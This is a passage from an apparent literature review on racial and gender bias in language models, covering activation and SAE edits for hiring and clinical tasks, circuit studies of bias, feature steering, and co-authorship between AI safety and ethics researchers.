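Karvonen and Marks took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real resumes partly because an earlier edit often stopped working when the prompt changed. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had used that edit to reduce racial bias in two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B.

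The applicants were fictional, and each one's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. University admissions profiles listed grades, activities and recommendations, while hiring profiles listed experience, education and referrals. Gemma admitted 62% of the white applicants and about 50% of the Black ones. This bias was in the opposite direction from the one in the later study. LLaMA preferred Asian and Latino applicants for jobs.

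To measure bias, Nguyen and Tan gave each profile a name from each of the four racial groups in turn. They recorded each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0, then computed the standard deviation of the four decisions. The bias score is the average over all profiles, multiplied by 100. It is zero if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma's score for hiring was 8.55. Two of six instructions to be fair raised this score to more than twice its original value, and the other four made Gemma reject everyone.

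To find where Gemma represented race, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace instead of a single direction. If P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace, the method combines the activations of two applicants:

new h = (I − P)h + P h′

Here h comes from the applicant under consideration and h′ from another applicant. Training adjusts the subspace to make the model's decision match the one it would make if the applicant under consideration had the other's name. In Gemma, the best subspaces produced the expected decision about 85% of the time. They had 500 dimensions, out of 2,048 in the whole vector.

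Replacing the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace with an average over all races lowered Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Setting that part to zero worked even better for admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant, so averaging was again safer than zeroing.

Editing a subspace learned from admissions reduced the bias score for hiring by 63%. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the same edit made Gemma reject almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace worked barely better than averaging the whole layer. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

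Several differences could explain why the later edit transferred better. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, changed one direction per attribute and edited every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer at the last position and trained their 500-dimensional subspace to change decisions. Such a large subspace may also contain information about qualifications or the format of the prompt. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and resumes.

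Race directions have also transferred between tasks in a model that makes predictions from tables of data. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) used activation patching to find the layers through which race affected predictions, then steered the activations. Steering made the predictions depend less on race across different tasks, with some loss of accuracy.

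### Rankings and summaries

Many employers use language models to rank or summarise job applications before a person decides. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these uses after interviewing companies that have adopted such tools. Goldfarb-Tarrant, one of the researchers, had earlier shown that WEAT was a poor guide to bias in downstream applications.

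They ranked resumes by how closely each one matched a job posting, then changed the applicant's name to suggest another race or gender. The exclusion rate is the share of resumes at the top of the ranking that drop out after this change:

exclusion = resumes that drop out of the top n / n

For the top five, the average was 45.75%. The favoured group depended on the model. White women were most often the largest group among the top resumes with Cohere's model, and white men with Mistral's.

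Seshadri and colleagues also tried changes that should not matter, such as swapping a name for another from the same group, adding typing errors and removing line breaks. These sometimes changed the rankings as much as a change of race or gender did. Removing a race direction would not make such a ranking dependable, since an applicant could still lose a place because a line break was removed. Yes-or-no decisions can also change when one name is swapped for another from the same group, so a useful audit would also measure how often this happens.

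The researchers compared properties of the summaries, such as tone and reading ease, and found significant differences more often between racial groups (up to about 20% of comparisons) than between genders (at most 3%). Affine editing might reduce these differences, but Karvonen and Marks tested it only on interview decisions.

### Gaps that depend on the model and the question

Different generations of models have favoured different groups in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of matched applicants for real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points. Each of the 13 later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. That is encouraging, but the models in the earlier study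 also looked fair until the prompt included details about the company.

A model can also favour different groups in different decisions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for applicants with identical work histories, and every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. The male and female versions also described applicants differently, with words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which accounted for part of the gap. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) finds that scores favouring women are widespread, but suggests that which gender a model favours may depend on how the employer frames the task and words the job description.

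A model may look fair with one prompt and not with another, so researchers have tried to detect the risk of bias from its activations. Karvonen and Marks found signs that SAE features for race and gender had more influence in the models that later showed larger gaps, but they had too few models to be confident. The approach also did not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

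*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) investigated the same problem in mortgage decisions. Gemma-3 12B approved applicants with Black and white names at equal rates, although its activations distinguished the two groups. Adding a multiple of the average difference between the two groups' activations to the middle layers reversed almost all the targeted decisions. Steering white applicants towards the Black average had much more effect than the reverse in Gemma, but less effect in Qwen2.5.

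They conclude that auditing decisions alone can miss a bias that a different prompt or further training might bring out. Their experiments with prompts and retraining support this better than their steering experiments, which added 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups. Steering that strong probably takes the activations well outside their normal range, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary applications.

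### Discrimination law and use by employers

Courts and regulators are examining automated hiring. As Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Gao and colleagues add that a screener that favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

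Lowering the average gap between groups does not guarantee that a system is legal. US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, using a practice that disproportionately excludes one group and isn't sufficiently justified by the job. Matched resumes come close to testing for disparate treatment, because only the name and pronouns differ. But if a model rejects ten people because they are Black and ten because they are white, all twenty have a complaint even though the average gap is zero. Karvonen and Marks report interview rates after editing, but not how many individual decisions still changed with the name.

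Matched resumes cannot reveal disparate impact. A model that rejects everyone with a two-year break in employment treats the male and female versions of each resume identically, but it may still exclude more women among real applicants because women more often take breaks to care for children. Editing a gender direction might not change this, since the model would be using the dates on the resume. An employer would have to compare outcomes among actual applicants and ask whether the job justifies the rule.

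Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they covered only Black and white applicants and only two genders. They also left out detailed job descriptions and the later stages of hiring. None of the follow-up studies from 2026 repeats the edit on their resumes or reports that an employer has used it on real applicants. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could apply it only to the four open models. An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude through an online service would need the company running the model to make the edit.

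## Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition of demographic groups

The edits to hiring models tried to cancel the effects of race and gender completely, because neither should affect who gets an interview. In medicine, however, a patient's sex can matter to the diagnosis. Only males get prostate cancer, only pregnant patients get pre-eclampsia, and about 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis (MS) are female. A clinical model that could not represent sex would make worse diagnoses, but one that associates MS too strongly with women may miss the disease in men. The aim is therefore to weaken exaggerated associations like this one while keeping accurate ones.

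### Changing a patient's sex inside a model

Earlier researchers had found that 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were female, compared with about 66% of real ones. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found similar exaggeration in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. When asked for 1,000 short patient descriptions for each of several diseases, the model made 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients female.

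To find where the model stores this association, they used activation patching. They ran the model on "The patient is Male", copied the output of one MLP at the word "Male", and inserted it into the same layer at the end of the disease's name. They scored each layer by

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the change and p* the probability after it. If patching raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47/0.94 = 0.5.

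For gender, the score peaked at layer 18, in the middle of the network. Inserting the activation unchanged had little effect on the vignettes, but when the researchers doubled it, every MS patient was male. The text remained about as fluent. This shows that the researchers could control the patient's gender, but it did not correct the bias, since a model that makes every MS patient male is further from the truth than the original.

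The activation for the word "prostate", taken from a request about prostate cancer, worked as well as the one for "Male". It also worked outside medicine, on the profession templates that Vig and colleagues had used. When the researchers multiplied it by five, it changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". The model therefore seems to use similar activations for a medical fact and for a stereotype, so deleting them to remove the stereotype could also damage the medical knowledge.

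In the vignettes, 69% of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were Black, compared with about 38% of US patients with the disease. Race was more spread out across the model's layers than gender was. Patching at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 changed the patient's race, but no single layer worked as reliably as layer 18 did for gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

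Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to test for bias in a clinical task. They took hospital summaries of 1,000 patients with anxiety, assigned each patient a gender or race by patching, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. Across four wordings of the question, the model answered yes more often for women than for men, by an average of 3.5 percentage points, and more often for Black patients than for white patients, by an average of 8.25 points. However, doctors diagnose depression more often in women. Without knowing which of these patients became depressed, nobody can tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

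### A race feature in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried to reduce racial bias with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and discharge summaries from patients who described themselves as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The researchers recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each summary and trained a linear probe to predict race from these values.

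In both models, the feature with the most weight responded to phrases such as "African American". This feature alone distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine use.

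The existing labels for SAE features came from ordinary text and were often misleading for clinical text. For example, a feature labeled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new labels based on clinical notes.

To test whether the race feature affected the model's answers, they strengthened it:

new strength = old strength + α × z_max

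where z_max is the highest strength of any feature for that input and α is a multiplier. They then asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white people changed it by −1 and 9 points. The models had to state the patient's race before answering, but none of their explanations mentioned it as a reason.

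These figures probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it may suggest violence directly. The researchers also chose α partly by how many yes answers it produced on a separate set of notes, which favours a large effect.

Removing the feature worked well when the models invented patients. The table shows the share of Black patients in 500 vignettes per condition.

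| Condition | Model | Unedited | Told to avoid stereotypes | Race feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Results on real notes were much weaker. Ahsan and Wallace added "African-American" or "white" to the same note and compared how strongly the model preferred yes to no, measured in log-odds. For uterine fibroids, the gap was 0.51, so the odds of a yes were about two thirds higher when the patient was Black. Setting nine race-related features to zero reduced this gap by only 0.05. This kind of edit made a small difference in two of the five tests and none in the other three. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth, which concerned cocaine.

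Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easy to isolate in a simple request but mixed with clinical concepts in a long note. If so, a feature for a disease could carry racial information, and deleting that feature would also remove medical knowledge. They did not aim for statistical parity, because it can lead a model to ignore clinically relevant differences.

### Guessing race from language and country

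Hospital notes can also suggest race indirectly, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied how three open models respond to such cues. They trained probes for race and searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe. Probes trained on explicit mentions led them to neurons for words such as "Asian" and "African", while probes trained on indirect mentions led them to neurons for places such as Russia, Vietnam and the Caribbean.

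The models made different mistakes when asked to infer a patient's race from indirect cues. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the white patients, so the model may have been linking Russia with Asia. Qwen 2.5 7B made 36 errors in total, most of which also involved labelling white patients as Asian. Mistral 7B made 21 errors, and its most common one was labelling white patients as Black.

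The researchers then reversed the effect of the neurons linked to the wrong answer and multiplied their strength by five. Doing this to the neurons for explicit racial terms corrected all the targeted errors in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Changing the neurons for places had less effect. With a multiplier of 20, Qwen gave no usable answer in 63% of cases.

These results cover only patients whom the model had misclassified in its most common way. Suppressing neurons for "Asian" could also stop the model from recognising Asian patients. The experiment therefore shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that the edit preserves recognition. Hu and colleagues conclude that bias comes from how a model uses its representation of race, not from the representation itself. Testing this requires measuring both stereotypes and recognition after the same edit.

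### Names, professions and education

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed stereotypes from Gemma 2 9B while keeping its ability to recognize demographic groups. The paper appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

Each prompt listed eight words and asked the model to write a label after each one. Two of the five tasks asked for the race or gender associated with a first name, which the researchers could check against labelled lists of names. Two asked for the race or gender of people in a profession, such as engineers, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. The fifth asked what level of education a profession requires. A successful edit would leave accuracy on names unchanged and spread the race and gender labels for professions more evenly.

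The researchers measured skew in the profession labels with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over categories c of P(c) × log[P(c) / R(c)]

Here P(c) is the share of a profession's labels that fall in category c, and R(c) is the share it should have. The paper sets R to equal shares for race and gender, and bases it on US labour statistics for education. With logarithms in base 2, a profession that always gets the label "female" scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1, and one that gets each gender half the time scores 0. The paper doesn't state the base, but one of its race scores, 1.784, would be impossible with natural logarithms.

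They chose SAE features to delete in two main ways. The attribution method estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's answer:

effect of feature f = log p(answer) − log p(answer with f set to zero)

The attribution method uses the same kind of fast approximation as SHIFT, the earlier method for deleting gender features. The correlation method looks for features whose strength rises and falls with a demographic label, whether or not they affect the answer. For each method, the researchers took the top 100 features in every layer and set them to zero just before the model wrote its label. They also tried this with the features that both methods selected, and with those that only the attribution method selected.

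In the table, the second column gives the task used to select the features. Lower KL means less skew.

| Attribute | Task used to select features | Method | Accuracy on names | KL for professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | Unedited | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race | Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race | Professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
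| Race | Professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender | None | Unedited | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender | Names | Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender | Names | Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender | Professions | Attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender | Professions | Correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The best result for race reduced the skew by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Race labels became more balanced for engineers and sheriffs but more skewed for janitors and carpenters. Deleting the correlation features selected from the profession task made the model much worse at recognising names and slightly increased the skew. Deleting only the features that both methods had selected from the name task nearly doubled the skew, to 1.784.

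For gender, the edits preserved recognition but left most of the stereotyping in place. If the logarithms are in base 2, a KL of 0.686 corresponds to giving a profession the same gender label about 94% of the time, and the best of these edits would lower that to about 93%.

The pattern was reversed for education. Deleting correlation features reduced the KL by 31%, from 1.692 to 1.172, while deleting attribution features increased it by 76%. The model then tended to answer "Bachelor" regardless of the profession. It had labelled teachers that way 75% of the time before the edit and every time afterwards. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, meaning the model falls back on the most common answer.

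Each profession appeared only eight times per task, so a few changed labels could alter its distribution considerably. The paper is also inconsistent about the result for lawyers. The main text reports that deleting correlation features made the model choose a doctorate more often, but the appendix reports a fall from 100% to 43%. Lawyers in the United States normally need a professional doctorate, so a fall would mean the edit removed accurate knowledge.

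### Whether the edit removed a stereotype

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition depend on separate mechanisms. The race result partly supports this, since the model lost much of its skew but could still recognise names. Other results suggest the edits were less specific.

Deleting the attribution features found for the education task lowered the KL for gender to 0.619, a larger reduction than any in the table. If gender stereotypes had a separate mechanism, features chosen for gender should have worked better than features chosen for education. The most influential features in the name tasks also had no obvious connection with race or gender. They responded to dates, numbers, computer code and technical language. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with certain groups. A simpler possibility is that these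 features help the model produce a formatted list.

The researchers also tested the gender edits on Winogender, the collection of sentences about pronouns that Vig and colleagues had used. On the 240 sentences that contradict an occupational stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with attribution features, 78.6% with correlation features, and 78.9% with only the attribution features that were not also correlation features. The last two sets share no features, yet they produced almost the same improvement. Gender information may be stored redundantly, or deleting many kinds of features may help on this test. The study did not include a comparison with random features, which could have separated these explanations.

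The effect of the edits depended on word order too. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every race edit reduced accuracy and increased the skew. In the original order, deleting attribution features also raised perplexity by an average of 30%, so the output became less regular even when the labels were valid. The best race edit raised perplexity by only 3.4%.

The results also differed in a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, where attribution reduced gender skew by about 24% without harming recognition but reduced race skew by less than 4%. This model recognised race from names only 61.8% of the time, so there was less recognition to preserve. The study shows that some edits can reduce stereotyped answers while leaving a model able to recognise a group, but it doesn't show that they remove a separate mechanism for stereotypes.

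### Bias components that move and overlap

Researchers who study connections between components have been more pessimistic. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for connections that carry bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much a bias score would change if one connection carried an activation from an altered prompt. For nationality, the prompt was "Afghan people are so", and the altered version replaced "Afghan" with "Emirati", a nationality for which they had observed no bias. For gender, they used sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded".

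The most important connections were mainly in a few layers, such as layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 Small. But the bias was only loosely localised, since even in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 it took about 40% of the top connections to reduce the bias score by 90%. The connections for gender and nationality barely overlapped. Adding "As expected" to the start of the sentence changed most of the nationality connections. Further training on Shakespeare also changed them, although the text was unrelated to nationality and the training did not change the bias.

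Chandna and colleagues then replaced the activations on the most important connections with those from the altered prompt. They checked how this affected two other tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical and finding names of people and places.

| Model | Prompt | Change in bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
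| GPT-2 Small | "The doctor did a mistake…" | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | "Afghan people are so" | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |
| Llama-2 | "The doctor did a mistake…" | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

They conclude that reducing bias generally weakens other abilities. But the effect varied enormously, and in one Llama-2 test the bias fell by a third with almost no loss of other abilities. This suggests that the overlap depends on the model and the prompt.

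Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, found a similar pattern in the same models and in Llama-3 8B. They studied whether models continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". Their 660 prompts covered 165 identities, including political, religious and professional ones. The most important connections were mostly in the middle and later layers.

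Further training changed the biased connections much more in some models than in others. After the models trained on Shakespeare, 92% of the top 300 connections for positive statements about "us" were the same as before in GPT-2 Small, but only 2% were in Llama-2. Training meant to reduce the bias left 98% of these connections in place in GPT-2 Small but none in Llama-3. An auditor could not assume that a list of biased connections from one version of a model would apply to the next.

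Unlike the other studies, this one compared its edits with changes to the same number of randomly chosen connections. The table shows the reduction in the bias score after patching 1% of the connections.

| Model | Selected connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The selected connections clearly mattered more than random ones. Both kinds of edit also harmed grammar judgements, common-sense reasoning and general text prediction. Prama and colleagues therefore warn that part of the reduction in bias may come from damage to the model, and they do not present the result as a way to remove bias.

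### Side effects of steering Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had already reported unintended effects from changing single SAE features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers tested 29 features by adding or subtracting a multiple of each one and measuring the results on BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias. General knowledge scores stayed fairly stable at steering strengths from −5 to 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

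A feature's label can be a poor guide to the effect of changing its strength. One feature, labeled "Gender bias awareness", responded to discussions of gender bias. Increasing its strength from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, even though the label might suggest a decrease. The same change also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. In another test, a feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by 3.9%.

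Strengthening two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, worked better, reducing bias in all nine categories with little loss of accuracy. Neither feature represents a demographic group. It may therefore be easier to encourage balanced answers in general than to find and remove each stereotype.

### A model that treats "black" as a colour

Removing a model's awareness of race can also make it harder for the model to avoid racial stereotypes. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that this happens during alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment.

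Some of their prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to words such as "revolver". Others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet", or with other negative and positive words. On these pairing prompts, an unbiased model should link "black" with the negative word half the time.

| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a negative statement about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
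| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment trained the model to reject openly biased statements but strengthened the indirect association. When the pairing prompts instead used names that suggest a person's race, the aligned model paired the Black names with negative words only 38.5% of the time.

The researchers suspected that the aligned model was reading "black" and "white" as colours. To check this in the 8-billion-parameter version, they copied its activations for these words into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They then calculated

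race-blind score = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

The aligned model scored 0.188 and the original scored −0.022, so only the aligned model leaned towards colour. With racially suggestive names, the aligned model scored −0.345, which shows that it could still represent race when the context was clear.

They next made the model more likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Replacing its activations for these words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of negative pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, and worked best in the early layers. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered the rate to 42.4%, close to an even split. In the version that changed only the early layers, agreement with openly biased statements also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. The version trained in all layers failed to answer in 16.8% of cases.

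Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race triggers the restraint the model learned during alignment. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments do not identify the mechanism. The 91.4% may not measure racial bias, because the rate was almost the same (93.6%) when the prompt stated that "black" and "white" were colours. Expressions such as "black mood" could produce this association without any reference to people. The researchers count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. By that definition the aligned model is more biased, but this does not show that it represents Black people more negatively, and the results for names suggest the opposite.

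### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an edit should preserve. Shan and Mueller mainly checked whether the model could still recognise the race or gender associated with a name, while Chandna's and Prama's teams checked grammar and other language skills. An edit can preserve that recognition and still damage language skills, and Shan and Mueller's perplexity results suggest that their edits often did, so the three studies are compatible on this point.

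The definition of bias matters at least as much. Chandna and colleagues' main score adds up the probabilities of positive or male words, without comparing groups. A connection that helps the model complete any sentence with a positive adjective would raise this score, so the connections it identifies should overlap somewhat with those used for ordinary language skills. Prama and colleagues also score connections by how positive or negative the continuations are, separately for "us" and "them". A score based on the difference between matched groups might identify fewer connections, and editing those might cause less damage.

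The effect of an edit also depends on the model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering in models before and after fine-tuning. In the original models, steering suppressed stereotypical answers, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, a difference that an overall bias score can hide. This could explain why an edit that works on one version of a model fails on another.

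The task's effect is clearest where researchers kept the model and method the same. Shan and Mueller's race edits stopped working when the label came first, and the race features that Ahsan and Wallace deleted mattered much more in invented vignettes than in real notes. Short prompts probably make bias look easier to isolate than it is in practice.

Researchers can sometimes reduce a model's stereotyped answers while it still recognises the demographic group, but they have not found a component that encodes only the stereotype. To show that an edit is selective, they would have to test both stereotyping and group recognition on the same model, compare the edit with a random one of the same size, and repeat the tests with different prompts.

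A medical test would also need the right target. Shan and Mueller aimed for equal shares of each race and gender, which makes sense when asking a model to guess an engineer's race. For MS, equal shares would understate how often the disease affects women. Ahsan and Wallace counted any fall in the share of Black patients as an improvement, but uterine fibroids are more common in Black women, so at some point a lower share would be an error. An edit to a clinical model should bring its predictions closer to the patient population without changing an individual's diagnosis when the symptoms are already enough to make it.

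## Who has worked with whom

Methods and datasets for studying bias have clearly passed between fairness and interpretability research. It is harder to establish whether the researchers worked together, and the answer depends partly on a division within interpretability.

### How interpretability split in two

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the NLP interpretability community to 2016, when researchers began publishing focused studies of how neural networks represent grammar. The community's workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 the main ACL conference had an interpretability track.

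That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah was studying image models and wanted to distinguish tracing the computations inside a network from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. This approach was new in computer vision, but when researchers from Olah's project moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had already studied the subject for five years.

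Many who joined them came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether. They often feared that language models could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because the findings might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know that this second community was growing.

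Some of the friction between the two groups concerned fairness. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and co-author of the mediation study of gender bias, commented on a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others that proposed making language models fairer and safer by controlling their internal representations. Belinkov called the work important but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Shauli Ravfogel, who led the development of INLP, also objected that others had already published some of the newer community's findings. Both researchers had tested their own methods on gender bias, so a newcomer who skipped the older literature would have missed much of the research on bias inside networks.

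NLP researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic, which signalled that they were taking part in the same discussion and helped them attract students and grants. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people now use the word for causal explanations, any study of a model's internals, the work of one community, and interpretability in general. The label therefore does not reliably show which research community someone comes from. Ahsan and colleagues describe their study of patient sex and race as the first use of mechanistic interpretability on language models for healthcare, but one of them, Byron Wallace, had co-written a well-known NLP critique of attention-based explanations in 2019.

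NLP interpretability researchers and the newer mechanistic interpretability community also showed signs of reconciliation. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and the newer community often invited NLP speakers to its meetings. Mor Geva, an NLP researcher, and Neel Nanda were among the organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2024. However, the newer community still sent little work to the interpretability tracks at NLP conferences. Both groups study interpretability, so a reconciliation would not necessarily bring either closer to fairness research.

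### Co-authors in safety and ethics

The largest study of the wider divide comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

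score = safety keywords found / (safety keywords found + ethics keywords found)

A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". Authors received scores from their papers in the same way.

The main result is about homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that connect two people in the same category. It was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The 83.1% cannot cover only ties between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, though Roytburg and Miller describe it that way. Every paper by a pure safety author scores 1 and every paper by a pure ethics author scores 0, so the two could not have written a paper together, and homophily among pure authors would be 100%.

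The ties across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side. The other two percentages fit this explanation. For every 100 ties between safety and ethics, they imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831

This matches the overall figure without a separate category for mixed authors.

The labels also make some homophily inevitable. Each joint paper moves both of its authors' scores in the same direction, so co-authors would tend to share a label even if nobody chose collaborators by subject. To test the result, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors and found far less homophily. But that shuffle also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' scores.

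They also studied the paths that connect researchers through co-authors. For example, Jesse Vig has written with Belinkov, Belinkov with Aaron Mueller, and Mueller with Zhengyang Shan, so Shan is three steps from Vig. In the full network, the 1% of authors with the most connections, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. This suggests that contact between the two groups depends on a few intermediaries.

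The table compares this figure with two kinds of randomised network. One keeps the co-authorships but shuffles the authors' labels. The other keeps each author's number of connections but changes whom they connect to.

| Share of safety–ethics paths passing through | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
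| Top 1%, after removing the 50 best-connected authors | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the main figure by only five percentage points. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many co-authors, and has nothing to do with safety or ethics. The drop to zero after removing 100 authors also occurs with shuffled labels, although Roytburg and Miller treat it as a sign of fragility.

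A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher.

Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51.0% were mixed, which also makes the divide look less sharp. But a mixed score is weak evidence of work across fields, because an ordinary technical paper could match both word lists. The safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency".

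The study is even less informative about fairness and interpretability. It counts "interpretability" as a safety keyword and "gender bias" and "debiasing" as ethics keywords. An NLP researcher who studies grammar in BERT and has no interest in AI safety would probably count as a safety researcher, while a paper that uses interpretability to reduce gender bias would count as mixed. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the mechanistic interpretability community published most of its early work. It is evidence of a moderate gap between safety and ethics, but it cannot show how large the gap is between fairness and interpretability.

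### Citations and opinions in NLP

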